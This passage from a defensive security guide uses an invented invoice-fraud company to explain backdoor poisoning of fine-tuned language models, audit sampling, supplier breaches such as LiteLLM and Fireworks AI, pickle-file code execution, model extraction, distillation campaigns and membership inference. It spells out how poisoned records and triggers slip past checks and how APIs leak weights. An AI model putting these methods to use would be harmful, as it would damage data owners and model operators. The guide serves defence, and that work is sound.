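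- The company's 2,000,000 invoices are 20 times as many as the largest fine-tuning dataset in that study.

Dataset size may matter least. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results, and in these formulas the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. They warn that slightly different data could have produced different formulas.

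The company can measure its own number the way it would test false corrections, but with correctly labelled trigger invoices added to the copied training data. It might try 50, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 records, with at least three runs of each, because Pallakonda and colleagues found differences between identical runs. Until it has a result, 250 is a reasonable figure for planning an audit, but not a safe limit.

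### The odds of finding 250 records among 600,000

Suppose 250 of reseller B's 600,000 invoices are poisoned and a reviewer checks 1,000 at random. Each poisoned invoice has a 599 in 600 chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 250 are left out is about (599/600)^250, or 66%, so the reviewer has about a 34% chance of sampling at least one.

More generally, if *K* of *N* records are poisoned and the reviewer checks *n*, then:

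```
chance of drawing at least one = 1 - (1 - n/N)^K   (approximately)
```

To reach 95%, the reviewer must check about 7,150 invoices. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of poison in B's file.

| Poisoned records | Chance that a check of 1,000 includes one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 17,700 |
| 250 | 34% | 7,150 |
| 750 | 71% | 2,400 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 900 |

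Sampling a poisoned invoice helps only if the reviewer recognises it. If he recognises one in ten poisoned invoices, checking 7,150 invoices finds the attack about 26% of the time, and he would need to check roughly 71,500 to reach 95%. Assuming two minutes per invoice for illustration, that is about 2,400 hours of work every month.

One in ten may be optimistic for a clean-label backdoor, because each invoice records a real sale and has the right label. The reviewer's best clue is the same odd phrase on several invoices, so he needs to draw at least two that contain it. A sample of 7,150 invoices includes two or more of these about 80% of the time, but they may be thousands of invoices apart. A computer search for repeated phrases would find them more easily.

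### What each check catches and misses

*AI Data Security* (2025) covers most of the checks below, but doesn't measure how well they work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency CISA published this guidance on protecting training data in May 2025, together with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA recommends it to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

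**Signed files and hashes.** A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature also lets the company confirm who approved that version. Under the guidance, a failed certificate check on a database should stop the training run until a full audit is complete. As with supplier A, a signature exposes only changes made after signing, so it would not catch the fraudster's invoices, which B would sign in good faith.

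The guidance recommends keeping provenance records in a signed ledger that users can add to but not rewrite, with an entry for every change. The ledger can't show that a source is honest.

Provenance can make audits much cheaper, however. Suppose B has 200 sources with 3,000 invoices each, and all 250 poisoned invoices come from one of them. Checking 35 from every source gives about a 95% chance of drawing one, but that still means 7,000 checks. If the company knows that only ten sources joined this month and suspects those, it needs 350. (These numbers are invented.)

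**Comparison across suppliers.** The company can compare A's and B's invoices by trade, amount, fraud rate and wording. This should reveal mixed-up currencies, a missing industry or a phrase found only in one supplier's legitimate invoices. For image datasets gathered from the web, the NSA guidance similarly suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker who sells to both A and B can defeat the comparison. Honest businesses also use unique phrases, so the list of suspicious ones will be long. Firm C labels both suppliers' invoices, so only a second labeller can reveal C's mistakes.

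**Training with and without one supplier.** The company trains one model on all the records and another on the 1,400,000 that don't come from B, then compares them on trusted test invoices. If B's data makes the model worse in general, the second model will do better. A targeted error will show up if the test set includes the targeted businesses. A backdoor will not show up on invoices without the trigger, because both models score them normally.

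The company can learn more from the comparison by running both models on B's invoices. The model trained without B's data was never trained on the trigger, so it should score the fraudster's suspicious-looking invoices high, while the full model scores them low. A reviewer who starts with the invoices whose scores differ most has a better chance of finding the fraudulent ones than a reviewer who samples at random. Unusual but honest invoices will also be among them, and even two models trained on identical data give somewhat different scores. The comparison adds an expensive training run each month, so the company might do it for B every month and for A less often.

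Some tools try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the finished model by searching for a small change to the input that reliably switches its answers. Others look at how the model represents its training records internally and pick out clusters that don't fit. According to the NIST taxonomy, most of these tools were built for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and two of the clustering and outlier methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. A trigger can also be an ordinary word, as the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment show, so a search for strange strings would miss it.

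According to research cited in the taxonomy, a backdoor can't be told apart from a natural pattern in the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. Better tools alone can't remove this limit. For example, a phrase that appears only on invoices labelled honest might be a trigger or might come from an honest firm. Someone has to contact the businesses behind the invoices to find out.

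Quarantine means holding each delivery for, say, a month before training on it, so that the supplier has time to discover and report a break-in. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar delay for website snapshots. The delay keeps the most recent frauds out of the training data, and it doesn't help against a supplier who will never report the problem. Rollback means limiting the damage after a discovery by returning to an earlier model and dataset. Last month's model is no safer if the poison arrived three months ago, so the company should keep several old versions, along with the records used to train each one.

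The guidance is weaker on two points. It suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Later experiments show that a larger clean dataset does little to dilute a fixed number of them, although training on clean data afterwards can help. The guidance also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from natural drift and abrupt ones from an attack. But a supplier who spreads poisoned records over many months would cause slow changes, and a backdoor might cause none until someone uses it.

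If the company can do only part of this list, it should start with provenance and old versions, because it can't remove B's bad records without them. It can also compare B's wording with A's, which takes little extra work. A random check of 1,000 invoices is still useful for catching careless mistakes, which usually affect far more than 250 records.

### What the contract should require

The NSA guidance says that buyers should strongly consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that has been hacked without noticing can still sign it honestly. The contract should therefore also give the buyer the information and access it needs to check the data itself.

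For reseller B, it could include these terms (the periods are invented):

- B names every source and gives 30 days' notice before it adds a new one.
- Each invoice carries a source identifier, a collection date and a list of later changes.
- B signs each delivery and provides a hash for every file.
- B keeps untouched originals for 12 months, so that the company can compare them with what it received.
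- B reports a suspected break-in within one day, even before it knows which records the intruder altered, and requires its sources to do the same.
- The company may contact a random sample of the businesses named on the invoices.
- B describes how it filters out bad records and provides test results.
- If B broke these terms, it pays for the extra training run and replaces the records.

B may refuse to name its sources, since the company could then buy from them directly. An independent auditor could hold the list and answer questions about it, or the company could accept the secrecy and limit how many invoices it takes from B. The contract should also let the company reject a delivery without penalty. Otherwise, staff who find a suspicious batch just before training will be under pressure to use it.

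Firm C needs different terms because it provides judgements instead of records. It should attach a labeller's identifier to each label, so that the company can withdraw one person's work without relabelling all 1,800,000 invoices. C should also let a second firm label a random sample without seeing C's labels. Where the two firms disagree, the company can ask for the evidence behind each label, such as proof that the goods arrived.

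## How a compromised vendor, library or downloaded model reaches your system

Firm C could label every invoice correctly and still expose the hypothetical invoice company to a breach. It holds copies of the invoices and a login to the company's systems, and anyone who breaks into C gets both. Other suppliers are dangerous because the company runs their software on its own machines. However good a supplier's data is, a threat model should therefore consider whether the supplier holds confidential data or logins and whether the company runs its code.

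| Supplier | What it holds | What it can reach | How a breach spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data or labelling firm | Customers' records, labelling instructions, staff logins | The stores where it collects work and returns results | Thieves copy several customers' data at once, or use the firm's login to enter a customer's store |
| Software library | Usually nothing of the customer's | Everything the program that loads it can read, including passwords | A malicious update runs on every machine that installs it |
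| Model hub, a site for sharing models and datasets | Model files, private uploads, access tokens | Any machine that downloads and opens a file | An intruder swaps a file, or uses a stolen token to upload a new version |
| Hosted-model provider | Prompts, answers, uploaded datasets, keys that customers store with it | Whatever those keys open | An intruder copies the data, then uses the keys in customers' systems |
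| Request router, which forwards each prompt to one of several providers | Prompts and answers, keys to the providers | Every provider on its routes | Any company along the route can copy the prompt |

Some suppliers don't fit neatly into any of these rows. Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI applications, holds its customers' keys to other firms' models. SecurityWeek reports that intruders got into one of Braintrust's cloud accounts and could probably reach those keys. The incident affected at least one customer, and three others noticed suspicious spikes in their AI usage.

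### From a security scanner to Mercor's customers

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 it suffered a breach that began two suppliers away, in Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The link between them was LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the attackers got in, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes what they released:

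1. LiteLLM's automated build process ran Trivy without pinning it, which means fixing the exact version to use. A compromised version ran during a scan.
2. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also contained long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could read them.
3. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public store of Python packages. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source code.
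4. On each machine that installed them, the malicious versions looked for keys and passwords to cloud services, databases and other systems. They sent what they found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's.

*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this claim, and it is unclear how Lapsus$ obtained any data.

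The four-terabyte figure is best treated as a claim. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents it as Mercor's finding, but its breakdown comes from court filings and the hackers. The same caution applies to the possible exposure of the AI developers' methods for selecting and labelling data.

The sources also conflict on the date of the malicious upload. The Next Web gives 27 March, while LiteLLM gives 24 March at 10:39 UTC. A separate timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) supports LiteLLM's date, which is almost certainly right. LiteLLM updated its notice on 27 March, which may explain The Next Web's date.

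Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, which would end at around 11:20. Integrity360 reports that the research firm FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 and that PyPI blocked the packages at 13:38. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that FutureSearch, which published it, was the first to report the attack to PyPI, so the 40-minute figure is hard to believe. A company searching its own logs should use LiteLLM's more cautious window for affected installations, from 10:39 to 16:00.

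Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that Mercor's security was inadequate and that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

The invoice company's instructions to firm C are a similar secret. They describe what the company counts as fraud, so a fraudster could use them to write invoices that look legitimate. They belong on the asset list along with the invoices.

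### One provider and three customers' breaches

Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies, much as the invented company's provider runs the model that writes explanations. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials to read secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. At first it reported no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' datasets or models. By 9 November it had found that the intruder had also accessed billing information and, in a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models.

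A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks attributes the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the companies' notices and observes that none of them confirms a single intrusion behind all the harm to customers. Three of those customers disclosed the following:

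| Customer | What Fireworks could reach | What the attacker obtained | When the customer heard, and what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A cloud store that Uber had built for it | Drivers' licence data, on 7 October | 9 October; cut the data connections that day |
| Cursor, which makes a code editor | A store of coding sessions, through a read-only key | Session records, some containing passwords | Told customers on 30 October; deactivated the key and moved its model traffic elsewhere |
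| Notion, which makes a workspace app | Transcripts of chats with its AI assistant | Transcripts from less than 1% of workspaces | 2 November; disconnected and deleted its data the next day |

Inc. Russia dates the start of the incident to 23 October, when the cloud provider had its own security problem. Uber lost its data two weeks earlier, so its loss must belong to the first intrusion. The attacker used valid Fireworks credentials, and Uber's alerts never went off. State filings listed in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* add up to 7,870 people in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. Inc. Russia gives a total of nearly 150,000 drivers, which is compatible with the lower figure because those filings cover only three states.

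Cursor's key could read only one store, but the store contained other credentials. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), the attacker used these to get into tools that Cursor used internally and found archived code and support data there. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The tampered copy stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

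The extension started without a click. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension added the attacker's login key to the developer's machine and opened a connection back to the attacker's server. The key did not work immediately on many machines because their remote-login service was off. Still, data theft from a model provider had put malicious code on the machines of people who may never have heard of Fireworks.

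Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep Notion's data, and that Notion did not explain in its notice why the transcripts were in storage. Fireworks says its service for running models keeps no data by default and that it found no impact on that service.

Both statements could be true. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Notion also used Fireworks to classify users' questions for a statistics feature, and that the stolen transcripts relate to that feature. The transcripts may have been taken from a dataset rather than from live traffic. A no-retention clause should therefore name every service that handles the data, including analytics and evaluation.

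### Two million prompts with marked credentials

A customer usually learns where its prompts went only after a provider reports a breach. HD Moore, head of research at the security firm Dragos, looked for leaks directly by planting canary tokens, which are fake credentials or links that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In a test from July to November 2026, his team seeded about two million prompts with these tokens. Each token went into one request to one provider, so any later use identified the request that had leaked (UA.News, *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*). Moore (2026) reports three provider breaches, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

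The evidence is strongest for the breaches at hosting providers. In the worst breach, attackers stole a couple of hundred fake keys to Amazon's cloud service, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests, some of which searched for stored files and other passwords. The providers had handled real customers' prompts alongside the fake ones, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the real ones too.

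Companies that resold access to models on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, so prompts could leak without a break-in. Moore sent identical requests containing planted credentials through different resellers and tracked which routes led to someone using the credentials.

The privacy settings also gave little protection on some routes. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models from July to October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", the share was about two-thirds. The laboratory's systems also opened links in prompts sent through US hosting companies that resold its models, so a customer could sign a contract with a US company without knowing who else would receive its data. Under30CEO adds that Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes and found a system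 it could not identify on hundreds of them.

An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key. An automated system might open every link it receives, whereas logging in with someone else's cloud key is hard to explain innocently. An opened link does show that the prompt's contents reached another system, and a visit months later suggests that someone kept them. The results don't give a leak rate for ordinary customers, because Dragos chose the routes and its prompts were bait. They also miss anyone who read a prompt and left the bait alone.

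Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter, a large router, responded to the findings by removing three providers and no longer offering 125 endpoints as zero-retention until they pass new checks, in some cases only as a precaution. The company is also adopting Dragos's method to check where providers forward requests.

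### Why opening a model file can run code

A model's weights are only numbers, but the file that holds them may contain more. PyTorch, a common library for building models, has long saved them in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction can name a function and the values to pass to it, and Python calls that function while it opens the file. This harmless example shows how:

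```
class Weights:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("this ran while the file was opening",))
```

If someone saves a `Weights` object as a pickle file, Python's standard loader will print the sentence when anyone opens the file. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs system commands. The code runs with the permissions of the program that opened the file, before anyone has used the model. On the invoice company's training server, it could read the 2,000,000 invoices and any cloud keys stored there.

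The safetensors format avoids this problem because its loader does not call any function from the file. The loader reads a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and then reads the numbers. Newer versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files to a short list of approved functions by default, although researchers found a way around an earlier version of that restriction.

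Neither measure makes a downloaded model trustworthy. A backdoor is in the model's weights, so a safetensors file can contain one. Some models also come with their own Python code, which a loading library will run if the user has enabled a setting such as `trust_remote_code`. An engineer who checks only the format of the weights could miss that code.

Scanners check a pickle file for calls to dangerous functions without loading it. They catch careless and familiar attacks but can miss a function that isn't on their list or a harmless-looking one that calls something dangerous. Python follows the file's instructions in order, so malicious instructions at the start still run if the rest of the file is damaged. A scanner that stops at the damaged part may report nothing. If the company needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can convert the file to safetensors on an isolated machine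 with no network connection and no secrets.

Users of a hub also depend on the hub's own security. Hugging Face, the largest model hub, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials in July 2026. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, so users had no particular reason to discard their downloads. Those who had recorded file hashes could check new downloads against them without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

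### Defences for firm C and the hosted model

The invoice company should start by sending suppliers less data, a defence that still helps after a supplier has been compromised. In November 2025 the analytics firm Mixpanel discovered that an intruder had copied data about some of OpenAI's API users. The breach exposed no chats, passwords or API keys, according to OpenAI's *Mixpanel incident* (2025), and an analytics firm had no need for them.

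Firm C needs to know whether two invoices name the same bank account, but it does not need the account number, so the company can replace each number with a code. The company can also release the invoices one day's work at a time. If C's 60 labellers spread 1,800,000 invoices evenly over 20 working days, they need 90,000 a day, so an intruder who got into C's queue would see only 5% of the month's invoices at once. (All figures in this example are invented.) Any copies that C keeps would weaken this protection, so labellers should work on a web page run by the company instead of downloading files.

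The hosted model currently receives every invoice with its score. The company could instead send it only a short list of reasons, such as "new bank account" and "round total", from which to write the explanation. The company could also request explanations only for scores above 0.5. If 4% of its 30 million monthly invoices score that high, the provider would receive 1.2 million short lists a month. The explanations would be less specific, and some customers might object.

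Next, the company should limit what each key can do and which networks it works from. C's login should let it read only that day's queue, send back only labels and connect only from C's office network. The network rule stops a thief who connects from elsewhere, but a thief already inside C's systems would look like a valid user, so the company also needs an alert on volume, perhaps at 100,000 invoices in a day. Cursor's case shows why the company should search the store for passwords before giving a supplier even read-only access.

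The hosted-model provider needs no key to the company's systems, but the company holds a key to the provider's service. Thieves known as LLMjackers could steal that key and use the service at the company's expense. TechRadar cites a Google report on one such group that cost its victims more than $100,000. A monthly spending limit would cap the company's loss, though customers would stop getting explanations once the thief had reached the limit.

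The third defence is to pin and verify packages. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the software with everything it needs, escaped the March attack because the image used pinned versions. The company should pin the library that calls the hosted model, the other libraries it depends on, and the tools that build and scan its software. It should also check each download against a recorded hash.

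Dholakia and Jaff now plan to have LiteLLM wait before adopting new versions of the packages it uses. Waiting even one day would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, but a long wait delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to make exceptions. LiteLLM has also begun signing its Docker images, which lets users detect an image published with a stolen password, unless the thief also got the signing key.

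The company can avoid the problem with C by refusing to install any labelling software C supplies. The hosted model is harder to check, because the company never receives the weights and so can't hash them. It can ask the provider for a fixed version and run the same 50 test cases on that version every week. If the explanations suddenly changed, the company would have reason to ask the provider what it had altered.

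The fourth step is to plant marked credentials. A fake cloud key would look out of place on an invoice, so the company could invent a few businesses and print a unique email address on each one's invoices. It would send different invoices to C and to the hosted model, and keep them all out of training. A message to one of those addresses would indicate which supplier had leaked the invoice. If the provider receives only short lists of reasons, the company could add a marked link to a few of those lists. Receiving no messages is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a thief may sell the invoices without contacting anyone on them.

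Finally, the company should rehearse cutting off each supplier, using the fallbacks in its table of entry points. If it drops C, it can keep last month's model in service until another firm has labelled the new invoices. Cutting the connection does not cancel passwords that were in the stolen data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November, but it took until 11 November to revoke the Notion API keys it found in affected users' messages.

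## How customers can copy a model or recover training data through its API

The hypothetical invoice company can decide how much its suppliers see, but it has to give its customers scores. Each score depends on the model's weights, which depend on the training invoices, so a customer who collects enough scores can learn something about both.

### Copying a small model with three queries

Suppose the company used a much simpler model than its fine-tuned language model. Logistic regression multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and turns the sum into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

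```
log(p / (1 - p)) = w·x + b
```

Here *x* is the list of *d* input numbers, *w* is the list of *d* weights, and *b* is the constant, or intercept. The customer chooses *x* and sees *p*, so he can calculate the log-odds on the left-hand side. Each query gives him one linear equation in the weights and intercept, and *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them all. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

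Take a model with two inputs, where *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. The attacker needs three queries:

| Query | Score | Log-odds | Score rounded to one decimal | Log-odds from the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

The log-odds for (0, 0) are the intercept, and subtracting the intercept from the log-odds in the other two rows gives the weights 2 and −1. With rounded scores, the same steps give weights of about (1.8, −0.8) and an intercept of about 0.4. For a new input of (−0.5, 1), this rough copy returns 0.21, while the real model returns 0.18.

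Extra queries remove most of the remaining error. The attacker can hold the first input at 0, raise the second, and find where the rounded score changes. It drops from 0.6 to 0.5 when the second input is about 0.30, and from 0.5 to 0.4 at about 0.70. The unrounded scores at those points must be 0.55 and 0.45, so the log-odds fall by 0.40 as the second input rises by 0.40, and the second weight is −1. If the attacker halves the search interval with each query, he can find each point to within a thousandth in ten queries.

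If the API returned only "fraud" or "not fraud", he could find the line where the answer switches but not how steeply the score changes around it. Weights of (4, −2) and an intercept of 1 would produce the same labels. Tramèr and colleagues made close copies from labels alone, but they needed many more queries than with scores. Using scores, they copied a model hosted on Amazon's machine-learning service with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

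### What an attack recovered from production language models

The company's real model takes text as input and has far too many weights to solve for this way. But the last step of a language model is also linear. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered that step from models OpenAI was selling access to.

In its last step, the model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a large matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and *h* is 1,024, each answer consists of 50,000 scores calculated from only 1,024 numbers. The answers to many prompts therefore contain only 1,024 independent patterns. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 full sets of scores can count these patterns to find *h*, and can reconstruct the matrix except for an unknown change of coordinates.

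The API returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let callers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could work out the full set of scores by doing this for different tokens in turn.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole final-layer matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The attack also found the hidden dimension, *h*, of the larger GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the paper estimated that recovering that model's matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the work beforehand. The attack does not produce a working copy, because all the earlier layers remain unknown. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards to make the attack harder. The paper suggested, as one defence, preventing callers from raising token scores and receiving probabilities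 in the same request. Each feature had a legitimate use, so a team that reviewed them separately could easily have approved both.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

Most copiers don't need the original weights. In distillation, the copier sends inputs to the model, keeps the answers, and trains their own model to reproduce them. A rival of the invoice company could send it real invoices and train on the returned scores. The rival's model would learn more from a score of 0.83 than from the label "fraud", because the score also shows how suspicious the invoice looked, and the written explanation adds the reasons. The copy would be least reliable on kinds of invoice the rival never sent. A copier who is a fraudster can also test fake invoices on the copy without sending the company any more queries.

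Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the technique is an attack only when the model's owner has not permitted it. Distillation can work with fairly little data. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it passed its R1 model's reasoning skills to smaller open models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1.

The invented invoice company's scoring task is much narrower. Most of the model-stealing papers that Grosse and colleagues reviewed used no more than 100,000 queries. Fourteen accounts, each sending the company's average of 7,500 requests a month, could reach that number in one month.

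### The campaigns that AI developers reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying abilities from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In some requests, the developers asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model worked examples. In others, they had it grade answers against a rubric, so that its grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

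Google also described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind, which it said ran from 22 April to 5 June. Uren (2026), in a newsletter on Lawfare, took the accusation as a sign that America would not beat the "distillation ecosystem".

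On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three firms Anthropic had named in February. The agencies say the six firms extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe several routes, including cloud platforms, resellers known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared.

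On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the working it does before answering. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with its next request. The campaign's operators took blocks from one conversation and tried to get a model in another to write them out in plain text. They did not break any encryption or enter any database, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

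OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could no longer use them after the companies acknowledged their report. OpenAI has since fixed a flaw that could let someone with another user's encrypted block recover its contents.

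### What the accused say, and how good the attribution is

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distilling existing ones. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, credited a new architecture, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of the release, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation.

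DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the September advisory, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims baseless and distillation a common practice, according to a translation of its statement in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively.

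Fairly good evidence shows that someone queried these models on a large scale, since several developers reported similar patterns, although all of them sell competing products. Outsiders have less evidence of who did it. Anthropic says it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are specific, but Anthropic has not published the records behind them. OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of its July activity to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link.

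The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they do not explain the discrepancy. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

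The least certain claim concerns how much the accused firms gained. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' model development and cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But how much of a model's ability came from the copied answers can't be determined from a count of requests. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers.

Another objection is that the accusers also trained on other people's work. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in early training data. Moonshot had released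 that model's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid the conduct it alleges. The objection is still a fair reply to complaints about stolen intellectual property, but it does not affect the security problem, because a company loses the same advantage to a copier however it gained it.

### Why limits on each account fail

An operator who wants to stop copying might first cap the number of requests per account. The reported campaigns show why this does little:

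| Reported activity | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February account, three developers | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September report, ten days of Moonshot's traffic | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

Accounts at the invoice company average 7,500 queries a month, so a cap low enough to block an account that sends 670 would stop nearly all business.

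These averages hide large differences. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or an average of at least 3,400 each. A per-account cap would slow a copier with few accounts. But the resellers can easily get more accounts. One ran over 20,000 at once, and they replace any that Anthropic bans. They also mix copying with unrelated customers' requests, so even someone who carefully checks one account may see nothing unusual.

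Someone can copy a model without using an account of their own. Tom's Hardware reports that developers buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. The invoice company's explanation provider could likewise train a copy on the invoices and scores it receives, unless the company sends the provider only short lists of reasons.

### Working out whether a record was in the training data

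A customer may want the training invoices more than the model. Membership inference works because models tend to fit the records they were trained on better than similar records outside the training data. The simplest version treats a very confident answer as a sign that the record was in the training data. It makes many mistakes, because a model may be just as confident about an easy invoice that it wasn't trained on.

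Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this by training many models of their own, some with the record in question and some without it. They then calculate:

```
            chance of the observed score if the record was in training
ratio  =  --------------------------------------------------------------
          chance of the observed score if the record was not in training
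```

Suppose an attacker's own models score a fraudulent invoice at about 0.95 when they have trained on it and about 0.80 when they have not. (These numbers are invented.) If the company's API returns 0.94, the invoice was probably in the training set. The company retrains monthly, so the attacker can also send the same invoice before and after a retraining and see whether its score jumps.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue that an attack should be judged by how many members of the training data it finds while wrongly flagging very few other records. For example, an attacker might test 1,000 invoices, of which 100 were in the training data. If his attack flags 10% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900, he ends up with ten correct flags and nine false ones, and he can't tell them apart.

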